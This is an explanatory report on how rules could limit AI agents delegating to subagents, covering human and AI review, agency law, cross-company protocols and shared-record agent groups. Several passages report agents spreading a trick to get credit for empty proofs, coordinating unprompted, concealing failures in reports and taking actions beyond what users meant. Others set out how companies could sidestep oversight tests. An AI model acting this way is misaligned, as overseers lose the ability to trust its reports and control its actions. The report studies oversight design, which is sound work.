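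Osogami responds that an agent isn't ready for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. Applied strictly, this standard would rule out most coding agents, because they can run programs they have just written. Osogami also admits having no solution for agents that collaborate by chance, without an orchestrator.

Osogami considers inference compute a poor measure, for reasons that also apply to the compute test. Models differ greatly in how much compute they need for the same result. One run can store results that another run uses, so it isn't always clear where a run begins and ends. An agent could also learn to do in one step what once took it a long search. A fixed threshold would therefore let through increasingly capable work as models became more efficient.

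The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it mostly doesn't regulate systems by their degree of autonomy. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most agents meet the Act's definition. However, most of the Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's risk category depends on its intended use, such as in courts or schools. An agent that takes ten actions without supervision can therefore fall into the same category as one that takes ten thousand. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act assumes systems have clear boundaries when they are deployed, which is often not true of agents.

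### Vague terms and software that changes

A lawyer might answer that the law doesn't need an exact line. For example, no simple formula separates employees from independent contractors. Courts commonly consider who controls how the work is done, who supplies the tools and who bears the risk of a loss, and calling someone a contractor in the contract doesn't settle the matter. Some cases are disputed, but most people know whether they are employees. Similarly, a calculator clearly isn't a subagent and a forked copy of the agent clearly is, even if the cases in between are arguable.

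This is a good reply to a company that merely relabels its subagents, for example as "text functions", because a court could look at what they do. The reply is weaker if the company changes the software itself. An employer who wants to turn employees into contractors usually has to give up some control over them, but a company may be able to restructure a group of agents while giving up much less.

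The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that getting around the instance test could lower performance only a little. In one version of their system, the main model's code could call only plain models, which each answered in a single pass. In another, it could call further systems with their own loops, up to three levels deep. The instance test would count these nested systems but not the plain calls. The scores below are for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini handling the calls.

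| Test | Plain calls only | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a code repository | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research across 1,000 documents | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Combining information from a long list | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Comparing pairs of items in a list | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Using only plain calls made a large difference on just one of the four tests. The tests involved reading and combining long texts, with a model from 2025, so the loss could be greater in AI research, where a subagent might have to run an experiment and fix its own mistakes. Still, a company under an instance-based ban would have a strong reason to try plain calls.

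The permissions test is even easier to get around. A Claude Code subagent's permission mode and persistent memory are set by optional lines in a text file, which a developer can delete. A company could avoid the compute threshold by splitting a large job into separate requests.

The model test is much harder to avoid, because the company would have to stop using models for the work. The discretion test is also fairly hard to avoid, because an orchestrator would have to spell out every step for its subagents and would end up doing much of their reasoning itself. A company could try to disguise a goal as a step in a procedure, such as "fix whatever is wrong", but a court would probably recognize it as a goal.

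But a lawsuit can take years, and a company might abandon the design in question before the case ended. Anthropic's guide to subagents, as of July 2026, lists changes to their behavior in more than a dozen releases of Claude Code. The harness also has to allow or refuse each call immediately, and it can't weigh factors as a judge would.

A vague term can work in a rule enforced by penalties, but not in the software setting that blocks a call. A law could set an exact test for the software to apply and also forbid arrangements with substantially the same effect as those the test blocks, which a regulator or court would judge afterwards. Companies would then have a reason not to look for designs that pass the test but defeat its purpose.

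### Which test suits which rule

The instance test is the best of the five for a ban on spawning. A false positive under a ban blocks harmless work. The instance test has only one, the scheduled program, and the condition about who made the call would remove it. The broader legal standard could then cover large scripts of plain calls. Caps on depth and fan-out also need the instance test, because they depend on counting agents.

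For a ban on assigning work, the discretion test is better than the instance test. When an orchestrator gives a follow-up task to an existing agent, the instance test misses it because no new loop starts, but the agent still receives a goal and decides how to reach it.

The discretion test also suits approval gates. If a script will apply the same question to each of 10,000 logs, a person can read the question and reasonably approve the whole job at once. Approving 10,000 open-ended goals at once would be much less meaningful, because the recipient of each goal would then make decisions the reviewer hadn't seen.

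The permissions test is the right one for the rule against giving a subagent more permissions than its parent, although it's a poor way to identify subagents. That rule is about what the recipient can do that the caller can't, whether or not the recipient is an agent. If the rule applied to every tool, it would also restrict the search service, so it would need exceptions for ordinary services.

A shared token budget hardly requires a line between subagents and tools. The model test can determine which calls to meter, and each call that uses a model then counts against the budget by the tokens it uses. False positives matter much less here than under a ban. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the page summary would use about 0.05%, while the script with 10,000 calls would use all of it. Splitting the script into smaller jobs wouldn't help, because there's no threshold for each job to stay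 under. The person's nightly agents would count against the budget too. But this is close to an ordinary limit on compute, and it would restrict an agent working alone just as much as an orchestrator with a hundred subagents.

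## Direction across companies and among equals

In most of the cases so far, one company ran all the agents and could look up which agent had started which. That gets harder when an agent buys work from another company's agent, and harder still when agents pick their own tasks from a shared record, because no agent gives orders.

### A chain of three companies

Suppose the researcher's agent has finished speeding up the training program and needs an outside check on the models the program produces. It sends a request to company B, which tests models for customers. Company B's agent decides that it needs new test questions and orders them from company C, where a third agent writes them. This is API chaining, in which one call to a software service triggers the next, here across three companies.

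| Agent | Who started it | Who instructs it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The researcher | The researcher | The researcher or her company |
| B | Company B, perhaps months earlier | Agent A, within company B's standing instructions | Company B, possibly at agent A's request |
| C | Company C | Agent B, within company C's standing instructions | Company C, possibly at agent B's request |

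Agent A directs agent B in that it sets B's task, but it didn't create B, can't switch B off, and has no contact with agent C. Agent A receives only a test report and a bill. Company B could have used one agent for a minute or 500 agents for a day, or given the job to an employee.

Companies increasingly pass such requests through a shared protocol, a set of rules for how programs exchange messages. The best known for agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that the first full version became final in March 2026 and that more than 150 organizations support the protocol.

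Under A2A, company B publishes an "agent card" at a fixed web address. The card describes what its agent can do, where to send requests and how to log in. Agent A's software reads the card and sends a message. Agent B may answer a simple request directly. Otherwise it opens a task with an ID. The task can be submitted or in progress, it can pause because agent B needs more information or a login, and it ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. Agent A can check the task's state periodically, keep a connection open for updates, or have updates sent to an address of its own. By default, its request waits until the task ends or pauses, so the program that runs agent A can treat a request to another company's agent like a slow tool call.

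Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is deliberately designed to hide agents' internal state from each other. An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* already listed cooperation without access to that state among its goals. As Ghumare describes the current version, the calling agent doesn't get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Agent A therefore can't learn from the protocol whether agent B delegated work to agent C.

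Stopping the work is just as indirect. Google Cloud's technical reference *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists an operation that cancels a task in progress, but another of the company's references, *Package a2a.v1*, adds "if supported". Even when canceling works, it applies only to the task that A gave to B. Agent A has no ID for the task that B gave to C, so C keeps writing questions unless B cancels that task.

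If agent B was already running, nobody in this chain has spawned an agent, so a ban on spawning doesn't apply. If company B starts a new agent for each customer, A's request has the same effect as spawning one. But only company B can see that, so the researcher's company can't apply most of the tests for a subagent.

A2A makes some delegation easier to spot. It standardizes how an agent delegates work to another agent, while a separate protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), standardizes how an agent uses a tool, so a log of A2A requests would be a rough list of delegations to outside agents. But Ghumare notes that in practice the same server handles both, and if a rule covered only A2A, a company could avoid the rule by offering its agent as an MCP tool.

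### Who answers for the last link

A long chain also makes it hard to tell which agent is at fault for an error. *RAILS* (2026), a proposal for settling transactions between agents, gives an example from shipping. An orchestrator hands the search for a shipment to a broker agent, which leaves the booking to a carrier agent. The carrier agent reserves a slot at a port and agrees to fees above the limit set for the orchestrator. The reservation is effectively irreversible, and the payment goes through. The orchestrator may have failed to pass on the limit, the broker may have dropped it, or the carrier may have ignored it.

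*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses an idea from management research to explain how such errors spread. Employees have a "zone of indifference", a range of orders they carry out without thinking about them. An AI model's zone is very wide, because the model complies with nearly any request that doesn't break a safety rule. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, a small misunderstanding at the start can therefore reach C without any agent questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them, with stricter safeguards for irreversible actions.

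*RAILS* proposes recording each handover in a linked chain of obligations and grading agents on their own work and on their choice of delegates and terms. Such a record could show where the fee limit disappeared, though someone would still have to decide who pays. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority.

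### What agency law requires of a subagent

The law of agency already has rules for people who appoint others to do work they were hired to do. For example, a broker (the agent) hired by a shipowner (the principal) to sell a ship abroad may want to appoint a local broker (the subagent). Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of American judge-made law, covers this case. The first broker needs actual or apparent authority to make the appointment. Authority is actual if the broker reasonably believes, from what the owner has said or done, that the owner wants the appointment made. It is apparent if an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the owner said or did, that the broker has authority to make it. The local broker then acts for both the owner and the first broker, and the first broker is responsible to the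 owner for what the local broker does.

California has put its version into a statute. Under *Civil Code section 2349*, unless the principal forbids it, an agent may delegate in four cases:

- The act is purely mechanical.
- The agent can't do it but the subagent lawfully can.
- Local custom allows the delegation.
- The principal has specially authorized it.

Under section 2350, an agent who appoints a subagent without authority to delegate is responsible for that subagent, who has no connection to the principal. If the appointment was lawful, section 2351 frees the original agent from responsibility to third persons for what the subagent does. This is consistent with the Restatement, whose rule is about what the agent owes the principal.

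Like the discretion test, the exception for mechanical acts separates routine work from work that needs judgment. The exception for custom is less useful for restricting delegation. Courts also read permission into general instructions. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites a case in which authority to hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included authority to arrange their housing and transport, because an agent's authority extends to whatever is usual and necessary for the job. Delegation is already usual in programming tools, so "make this program faster" could well imply permission to use subagents.

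The requirement of authority carries over to software fairly well. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) models delegation between agents on contract law. A person can limit which permissions an agent passes on, under what conditions (such as only within the EU), and down to what depth *K*. If *K* = 1 and the researcher's agent is the first delegate, agent A could hire agent B, but B couldn't hire C. This works only if company B runs software that respects the limit and can determine which of two permissions is narrower. *Overlaying Governance* leaves that ordering to be worked out for each field.

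Responsibility extends to companies, but not to their AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a comment in the Restatement that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and can't be principals or agents. On this view, Agent A is legally a tool of the researcher's company, like a telephone. Blycha and colleagues cite two 2024 decisions consistent with this view. A Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its statements, and an American court allowed a claim that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employer's agent.

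So the legal relationships are between companies, but the rules on subagents still may not apply, because an agent in the legal sense works on behalf of the principal and under its control. A company that tests models on its own standard terms looks more like an ordinary supplier. Whether it may subcontract to company C would depend on its contract.

*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a human agent, unlike software, consents to the principal's control. In agency law, the duty of loyalty rests on that consent, and a person who breaches that duty can be sued. Treating software as a legal agent could even leave the people it harms worse off. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argues that a principal isn't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. If an AI agent exceeded its authority, its user could escape liability, and the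 software has no money to pay damages. Other scholars think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as agents become more autonomous.

A more basic problem with using agency law as a model for pacing is that it protects the principal. An AI company that wants 10,000 subagents can authorize them, which makes every appointment proper. A pacing rule could keep agency law's default that delegation needs permission, but someone other than the company would have to set the limits of that permission.

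### Agents that choose their own work

In the example with five changes to a training program, the orchestrator could have just written the five ideas in a file, which would serve as a job queue. Five agents that the researcher had already started could each have taken one idea, marked it as taken and added the result to the file. The orchestrator would still have directed the work, but without contacting the other agents. If every agent can add ideas to the file, they all share in directing the work.

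Blackboard systems take this further by having each program read a common record, add what it can and leave the rest to others. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and developers have recently revived it for language models, using either a text that every agent reads or a shared set of files.

*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ScaleMAS, a system that researchers at Meta and Harvard built on this principle and released in October 2026. All the agents run the same software with the same prompt. None has a role, assigns work or sends messages to another agent. Besides using its usual tools, each agent can publish messages to a shared store, search the store by content and open a message at a known address. Each message records one finished subtask, its result, a short rationale and references to the earlier messages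 or other material it builds on.

With many agents writing, each needs a way to find the few messages worth reading. ScaleMAS gives every message a weight, *s*, which starts at 0. When another message cites it, the weight rises to

*s* + *α*(1 − *s*)

where *α* is a fixed fraction. If *α* were 0.5, one citation would raise the weight to 0.5 and a second to 0.75, ignoring the gradual decay that all weights undergo. A search ranks messages by this weight plus a score, from 0 to 1, for how well their words match the query. It returns only the top few, so an agent never has to read more per search when the group grows.

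In one example, the agents have to identify a West African pastor from a few clues, including a six-episode podcast in 2018. One agent publishes a candidate and then a message verifying one of the clues. Another agent, searching separately, finds the second message, follows its reference to the first and combines them into a conclusion. Neither agent addresses the other or waits for it.

Qi and colleagues tested ScaleMAS on searching web documents, proving theorems, fixing software and finding contradictions planted in software manuals. With Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, raising the number of agents from one to 16 increased the score from 38.1% to 65.3% on the web questions and from 24.0% to 56.0% on the theorems. With more agents, the theorem score leveled off just below 60%. Software repair stopped improving after eight agents. On the contradictions, the score rose from 4.1% with one agent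 to 29.4% with 16 and 50.9% with 128. Claude-5-Sonnet, a stronger model, went from 10.6% to 57.5% with eight agents on a harder set of contradictions. ScaleMAS beat a system with an orchestrator that used the same amount of inference compute.

Some of that improvement would come from running more agents even if they never communicated. To separate the effects, Qi and colleagues ran four Qwen agents in three ways.

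| Test | Shared store | Each agent sees only its own messages | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web questions | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Theorems | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Software repair | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Contradictions | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

Access to other agents' messages added 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The agents also came to divide the work without anyone telling them to. With two agents, 9% of correct answers to web questions drew on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. With eight agents, the share was 24%.

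The shared store does part of an orchestrator's job, because its ranking formula determines what each agent reads next. When Qi and colleagues removed the citation weights, eight agents' score on the web questions fell from 60.0% to 40.8%. Putting everyone's work in one place isn't enough, since a blackboard-style system in which every agent reads the whole shared text never scored above 7% on the contradictions.

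A group like this is also hard to stop by removing agents. In one test, each agent had a chance of dropping out at each step. At 20%, the system with an orchestrator lost more than half its score because everything depended on one agent. At 80%, eight ScaleMAS agents still solved 22.0% of the theorems. An operator who wanted to stop the group would do better to shut down the store.

These results suggest that an AI company could give up orchestrators and lose little, at least on work that resembles the tests. None of the tests involved AI research, where an experiment can take days and agents compete for the same computers. Somebody may have to decide which experiments to run, and a ranking formula could be a poor substitute for their judgment.

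Agents in a shared environment can also pick up bad behavior from each other. Google DeepMind ran a simulated mathematics conference with 100 agents. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) reports that a way to get credit for empty proofs spread through the group while other agents reported it. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* (2026) reports that in the 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents in separate test runs coordinated although nobody had set any of them up to direct the others. Anthropic's chief executive gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing AI development (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

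### Rules on spawning and rules on shared records

Banning agents from spawning other agents or assigning them work wouldn't affect ScaleMAS, because a person can start all 128 agents and no agent assigns work. A cap on how many agents each person may run would cover all 128.

Job queues leave another gap. Cloud software commonly starts more workers when a queue gets long and shuts them down when it empties. If the workers are agents, an agent that adds a thousand tasks to the queue can set hundreds of others to work. A ban on spawning, read literally, would allow this because the first agent only added tasks to a list.

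A rule could instead target the shared record, for example by forbidding agents to read what other agents have written. That would prohibit far too much. Two engineers at an online shop may each have an agent working on the same code, and each agent has to read the other's changes to avoid breaking them. The rule would also cover lists of known bugs, shared documents, email and much of the web, which Qi and colleagues took as the model for their store. It would even stop agents from checking other agents' logs for signs of misbehavior, which is itself a safety measure.

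A narrower rule might cover only records that exist to coordinate agents. But a company could move the same messages into comments in its code, where they would be hard to tell from ordinary notes between programmers. A rule could also treat all the agents that use one record as a single group and cap the group's size. For a public code library, the group would include the agents of thousands of strangers. Counting only the agents that one company runs would avoid this, but the shared record would then hardly matter, and the rule would be close to a company-wide cap on running agents.

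Such a cap would still miss the work that agents B and C do for the researcher. A shared compute budget could include that work if suppliers reported how much compute they used. Suppose the researcher has a budget of 10 million tokens, and her own agent uses 3 million, company B's uses 4 million and company C's uses 3 million. The whole budget is gone, but her company's software shows only 30% of it used. Company B would have to report both its own use and company C's. A2A supports extensions, which could perhaps carry these figures.

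For AI research, this gap is probably smaller than the one that groups like ScaleMAS create. AI companies guard their training code and are unlikely to send much of it to outside agents. They could more easily buy work that reveals few secrets, such as writing test questions or producing training data.

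## What human review of delegated work would have to mean

Most versions of a limit on delegation would still let agents direct other agents if a person reviews the work. How much such a rule restricts depends on what counts as review. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a reasonable minimum: reviewers need information they can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to step in, and some way to change what happens. If any of these is missing, approval is "largely formal". A researcher with a one-line summary and an "approve" button may have the authority to step in but little usable information, time, or means of changing what happens.

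### Five points at which a person could approve

In the earlier example, an orchestrator had five subagents try to speed up a training program. The researcher could have approved the work when the orchestrator had a plan, when it started each subagent, when each subagent reported, when the orchestrator had combined the results, or when someone wanted to use the new program.

When a subagent starts, the person reviewing it can see its task and what it may access. She can't judge the quality of the work yet, but she can catch an excessive number of subagents or a task she never asked for. An unrequested task is harder to spot later. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorized to the subagent.

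A plan shows her the five changes and how the orchestrator will test them, so she could object that larger batches often lower the test score. But it can't show her mistakes made in carrying it out, and a sensible plan can make a bad result look better than it is. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check a web-browsing agent's answers. Those who accepted wrong answers often pointed to the agent's "reasonable" process.

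To approve each output, a reviewer has to read the subagent's code and perhaps rerun its test. This is her best chance of finding a bug in, say, the data loading. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people can't reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, and note that agents' reports sometimes conceal failures.

The pooled result is a single program that runs in 24 minutes. She can now test whether the three merged changes work together, but she doesn't see the two that the orchestrator discarded, and she can't tell how reliable the subagents are. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026), a mathematical model of limited review, calls this second problem masking. If agents get 67% of their tasks right and a checker fixes 70% of their mistakes, 90% of the finished work is right, so someone who looks only at finished work could trust the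 agents far too much.

Human review covers the purpose of the work only if a person approves how it will be used. The same code might speed up a small experiment or the training of the company's next model.

The timing of an approval also matters for pacing. Requiring approval for subagents and plans holds AI labor back before it happens. The other approvals come after the agents have done the work, so they slow it only if the agents must wait for an answer before starting anything else. Otherwise the company keeps as many agents running as before and accumulates unread results.

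### Eighty reviews a day

If each review takes six minutes, a reviewer can complete 80 in an eight-hour day spent only on reviews. If each subagent finishes 24 tasks a day and she reads every output, she can keep up with about three subagents (80 ÷ 24). If she instead reads one pooled result for each batch of 50 tasks, her 80 reviews cover 4,000 tasks, a day's work for about 167 subagents. Reviewing batches rather than individual outputs therefore allows 50 times as much work per reviewer, although both practices satisfy a rule that "a person must review the work".

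| What the reviewer approves | Tasks per approval | Subagents per reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Each output | 1 | 3 |
| Each new subagent, if it runs for one day | 24 | 80 |
| Each plan or pooled result for 50 tasks | 50 | 167 |
| Each use, if it draws on ten pooled results | 500 | 1,667 |

She gains the extra capacity by not reading the outputs. Six minutes for 50 tasks is about seven seconds per task. Reading all 50 outputs at six minutes each would take five hours and limit her to three subagents again.

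Six minutes may be too little to review even one output. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent for short Python tasks. In some tasks, the agent's code had a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on a task when they missed the fault and 10.8 minutes when they resolved it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. At 10.8 minutes per output, a reviewer would get through 44 a day and support fewer than two subagents, even for tasks that each involved just one function.

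She could also read only some of the outputs. In Azevedo's model, agents get a share *σ* of their tasks right, the reviewer catches a share *c* of the mistakes she looks at, and at least a share *p* of the finished work has to be right. The share of outputs she must review is then at least

(*p* − *σ*) / ((1 − *σ*)*c*)

In Azevedo's example, agents are right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the mistakes and the target accuracy is 80%. She has to review 85% of the outputs, so she can support four subagents instead of three. If the agents improve to 75%, she has to review only 31% and can support 11. Once they reach 80%, she doesn't have to review anything. A rule that requires just enough review to meet a quality target would therefore loosen as AI improves, when a pacing rule would most need to hold.

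### How closely people look

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most prompts are for routine commands.

A better test is whether people reject a command they should reject. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have had less reason to be careful. But by June 2026, 62% of real users had either bypassed the permission checks or told Claude Code not to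 ask again about certain commands, so they no longer saw some prompts at all.

Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for a different approach, but the gap still suggests that people pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

People also miss faults when they have time to look for them. The participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* could read, edit and test the code for as long as they liked, and they knew that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. They still failed to fix the hidden fault in 43 of 71 cases. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure made participants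 more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Overall, the participants fixed 39% of the hidden faults. If a reviewer fixed mistakes at that rate and the agents were right 55% of the time, only 73% of the work would be correct after the reviewer had read every output, which is below the 80% target.

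A clearer display may not help much. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built one that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged answers, half of which were wrong. The new display cut the average time for spotting a wrong answer from 271 to 230 seconds. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which means little with so few people. When participants did accept a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6).

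Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, probably explains some of these results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. An approval gate could easily discourage corrections in the same way if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation.

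Reviewers may also get worse over the years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who delegate their work gradually lose the skills they need to judge it. They recommend adding deliberate points of friction, rotating reviewers, and training people to notice when they're tired.

### Reviewing everything or choosing the points

An international consensus from a May 2026 meeting in Singapore starts from these limits. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers, government safety institutes and universities, concluded that people can't approve every action as agents' chains of actions grow longer and more complex. People should instead make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They can also monitor agents as they run, review work in batches and use AI to help. Approval requirements can be looser for agents that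 prove reliable. When agents delegate to subagents, whoever operates the orchestration is responsible for keeping oversight coherent along the whole chain.

The evidence on attention supports this. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught one dangerous command in 20, and a reviewer who reads 80 outputs a day is well past that point. Choosing carefully when to review can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out when to pause an agent so that its mistakes wouldn't spread and force it to redo many steps. They tested the method with 48 people who monitored agents and fixed their mistakes. The participants finished 13.5% faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 preferred the new method.

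If review is meant to pace AI research, though, it should slow work down rather than speed it up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) urges policymakers to develop ways to "pace and constrain" the expansion of automated AI research. Requiring a person to read every output would limit each reviewer to about three subagents. Requiring approval only for risky or irreversible actions would barely slow AI research, because most of its steps are neither. A researcher can undo a failed experiment with a new update rule by deleting a file, yet ten thousand such experiments might produce a much stronger model. Loosening the review requirements for reliable agents would also remove the delay just as those agents became more useful.

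But reading every output is an unreliable way to cause delay, because nothing forces a reviewer to spend six minutes on each one. A reviewer who takes 30 seconds can approve 960 outputs a day and support 40 subagents. A company in a hurry would welcome that, and it could also hire more reviewers. A law could set a maximum number of approvals per person per day, but then the maximum would control the pace, and a cap on agents or a compute budget could do that without making anyone read 80 outputs a day. It seems better to use a cap or budget and save people's attention for the decisions that most need it.

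*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a review that would be harder to rush. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, which might include hundreds of agent runs, and question the people responsible for it as in a thesis defense. Those people couldn't use AI during the audit. Together they would need a thorough understanding of the design, what the code does and how the work was done, but they wouldn't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

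Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the outputs. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person to understand the work. The audits they propose would limit AI labor to what people can explain, and checking only a sample would keep the work of auditing down. But the audits wouldn't set a specific limit on the number of agents, because three people with a good grasp of the design might be able to explain the work of five subagents or of five hundred.

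### When the reviewer is an AI

A company that finds human review too slow can have AI do some of it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. Anthropic compares this to Amdahl's law, a computing rule which says that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. It responded by having a group of AI agents review nearly every code change. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. A person still has to approve each change. At OpenAI, a researcher known as roon wrote that staff have "no choice" but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced.

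Accuracy is a good reason to count AI review. In the test, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers blocked only six that the check let through. The company estimates that a Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

The check does worse when the danger depends on what the user meant. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. In those misses, it usually identified the risky action but inferred too much from the user's words, such as taking "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote that the check was not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high. The check can block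 an agent from handing work to a subagent, but it can only add a warning when the subagent returns its results.

In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing permission prompts with this check by default on its individual and team plans. Users at business customers that have adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. They may already have been heavier users, but the prompts probably slowed people down, even though they caught few dangerous commands.

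For pacing, approval by an AI shouldn't count. A company can add AI reviewers in the same way as subagents, by buying more inference compute, so the number of people would no longer limit the amount of AI labor. (The reviewers may also be agents themselves, which a ban on delegation would have to allow for.)

The limit also weakens if an AI does nothing but choose which outputs a person sees. Suppose the reviewer reads only the outputs that an AI check flags. The first stage of Anthropic's check flags 8.5% of harmless actions. If an AI flagged the same share of subagents' outputs, one person could support 39 subagents. The second stage reduces the rate for harmless actions to 0.4%, and at that rate one person could support 833. The company could multiply its AI labor by about 20 by adjusting the filter, while the reviewer still read everything that reached her.

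A rule could require AI review as well as a person's approval and count only the person's approval toward the limit. The person would then need some way to check the AI reviewer. The Singapore contributors warn that when companies use AI to oversee AI, their staff may struggle to understand and verify the oversight. A person could partly remedy this by reading a random sample of the outputs that the AI reviewer has passed. If she read one in 50, she could cover about 167 subagents, the same number as with pooled batches of 50, and estimate how often the AI reviewer is wrong.

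## What teams of agents add over a single agent

A company under a limit on delegation would still have its models and inference compute, and it could use both to run agents that work alone. The limit could therefore slow its AI research only by removing whatever advantage a team has over a single agent with the same resources. Experiments since late 2025 have found that teams do anywhere from 81% better to 70% worse than a single agent, depending mostly on whether the job splits into parts that agents can do separately.

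### Why the comparison has to hold compute equal

If three agents answer an exam question, read one another's answers and then answer again, they may beat one agent that answers once because the discussion helped, or because they produced six answers instead of one. A single model often does better if it answers several times and a program picks the most common answer, and it may also do better if it thinks for longer. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates these three ways of using compute: more samples, more thinking and more agents. Agents read one another's work only in the third.

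Discussion is expensive because agents have to read as well as write. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works through an invented case in which the question takes 400 tokens and each answer takes 100. The first round costs 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second, each agent also reads two 100-token answers, so the round costs 3 × 700 = 2,100. The total of 3,600 tokens would pay for 7.2 separate answers. For *K* agents and *T* rounds, the number of separate answers with the same cost is

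*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (here 100 out of 500, or 0.2). In the invented case, a single answer is right 60% of the time and the team is right 70% of the time. But a vote among separate answers that cost as much as the team is right 72% of the time, so an apparent gain of ten points is really a loss of two.

Real results can flip in the same way. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents reached 71.5% after a debate, but a simple vote among the same agents before the debate would have reached 74.7%.

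The reanalysis covers 516 team set-ups from nine studies. Among comparisons that also included repeated samples, teams beat a single answer in 123, but 53 of those wins disappeared against the repeated samples. Across 474 comparisons with repeated samples or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and won 26% of the time. This average doesn't represent agent teams in general, because six of the nine studies are skeptical audits and many of the set-ups are debates over exam-style questions, in which the agents don't divide up the work.

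Debates can disappoint because agents that all have the same evidence can't add to it by talking, and the talking can use compute that a single agent might have used better. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test, with the small 2024 model Llama 3.1 8B, a debate got 56.7% of 250 questions right using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 separate answers got 58.1% right using 13,982.

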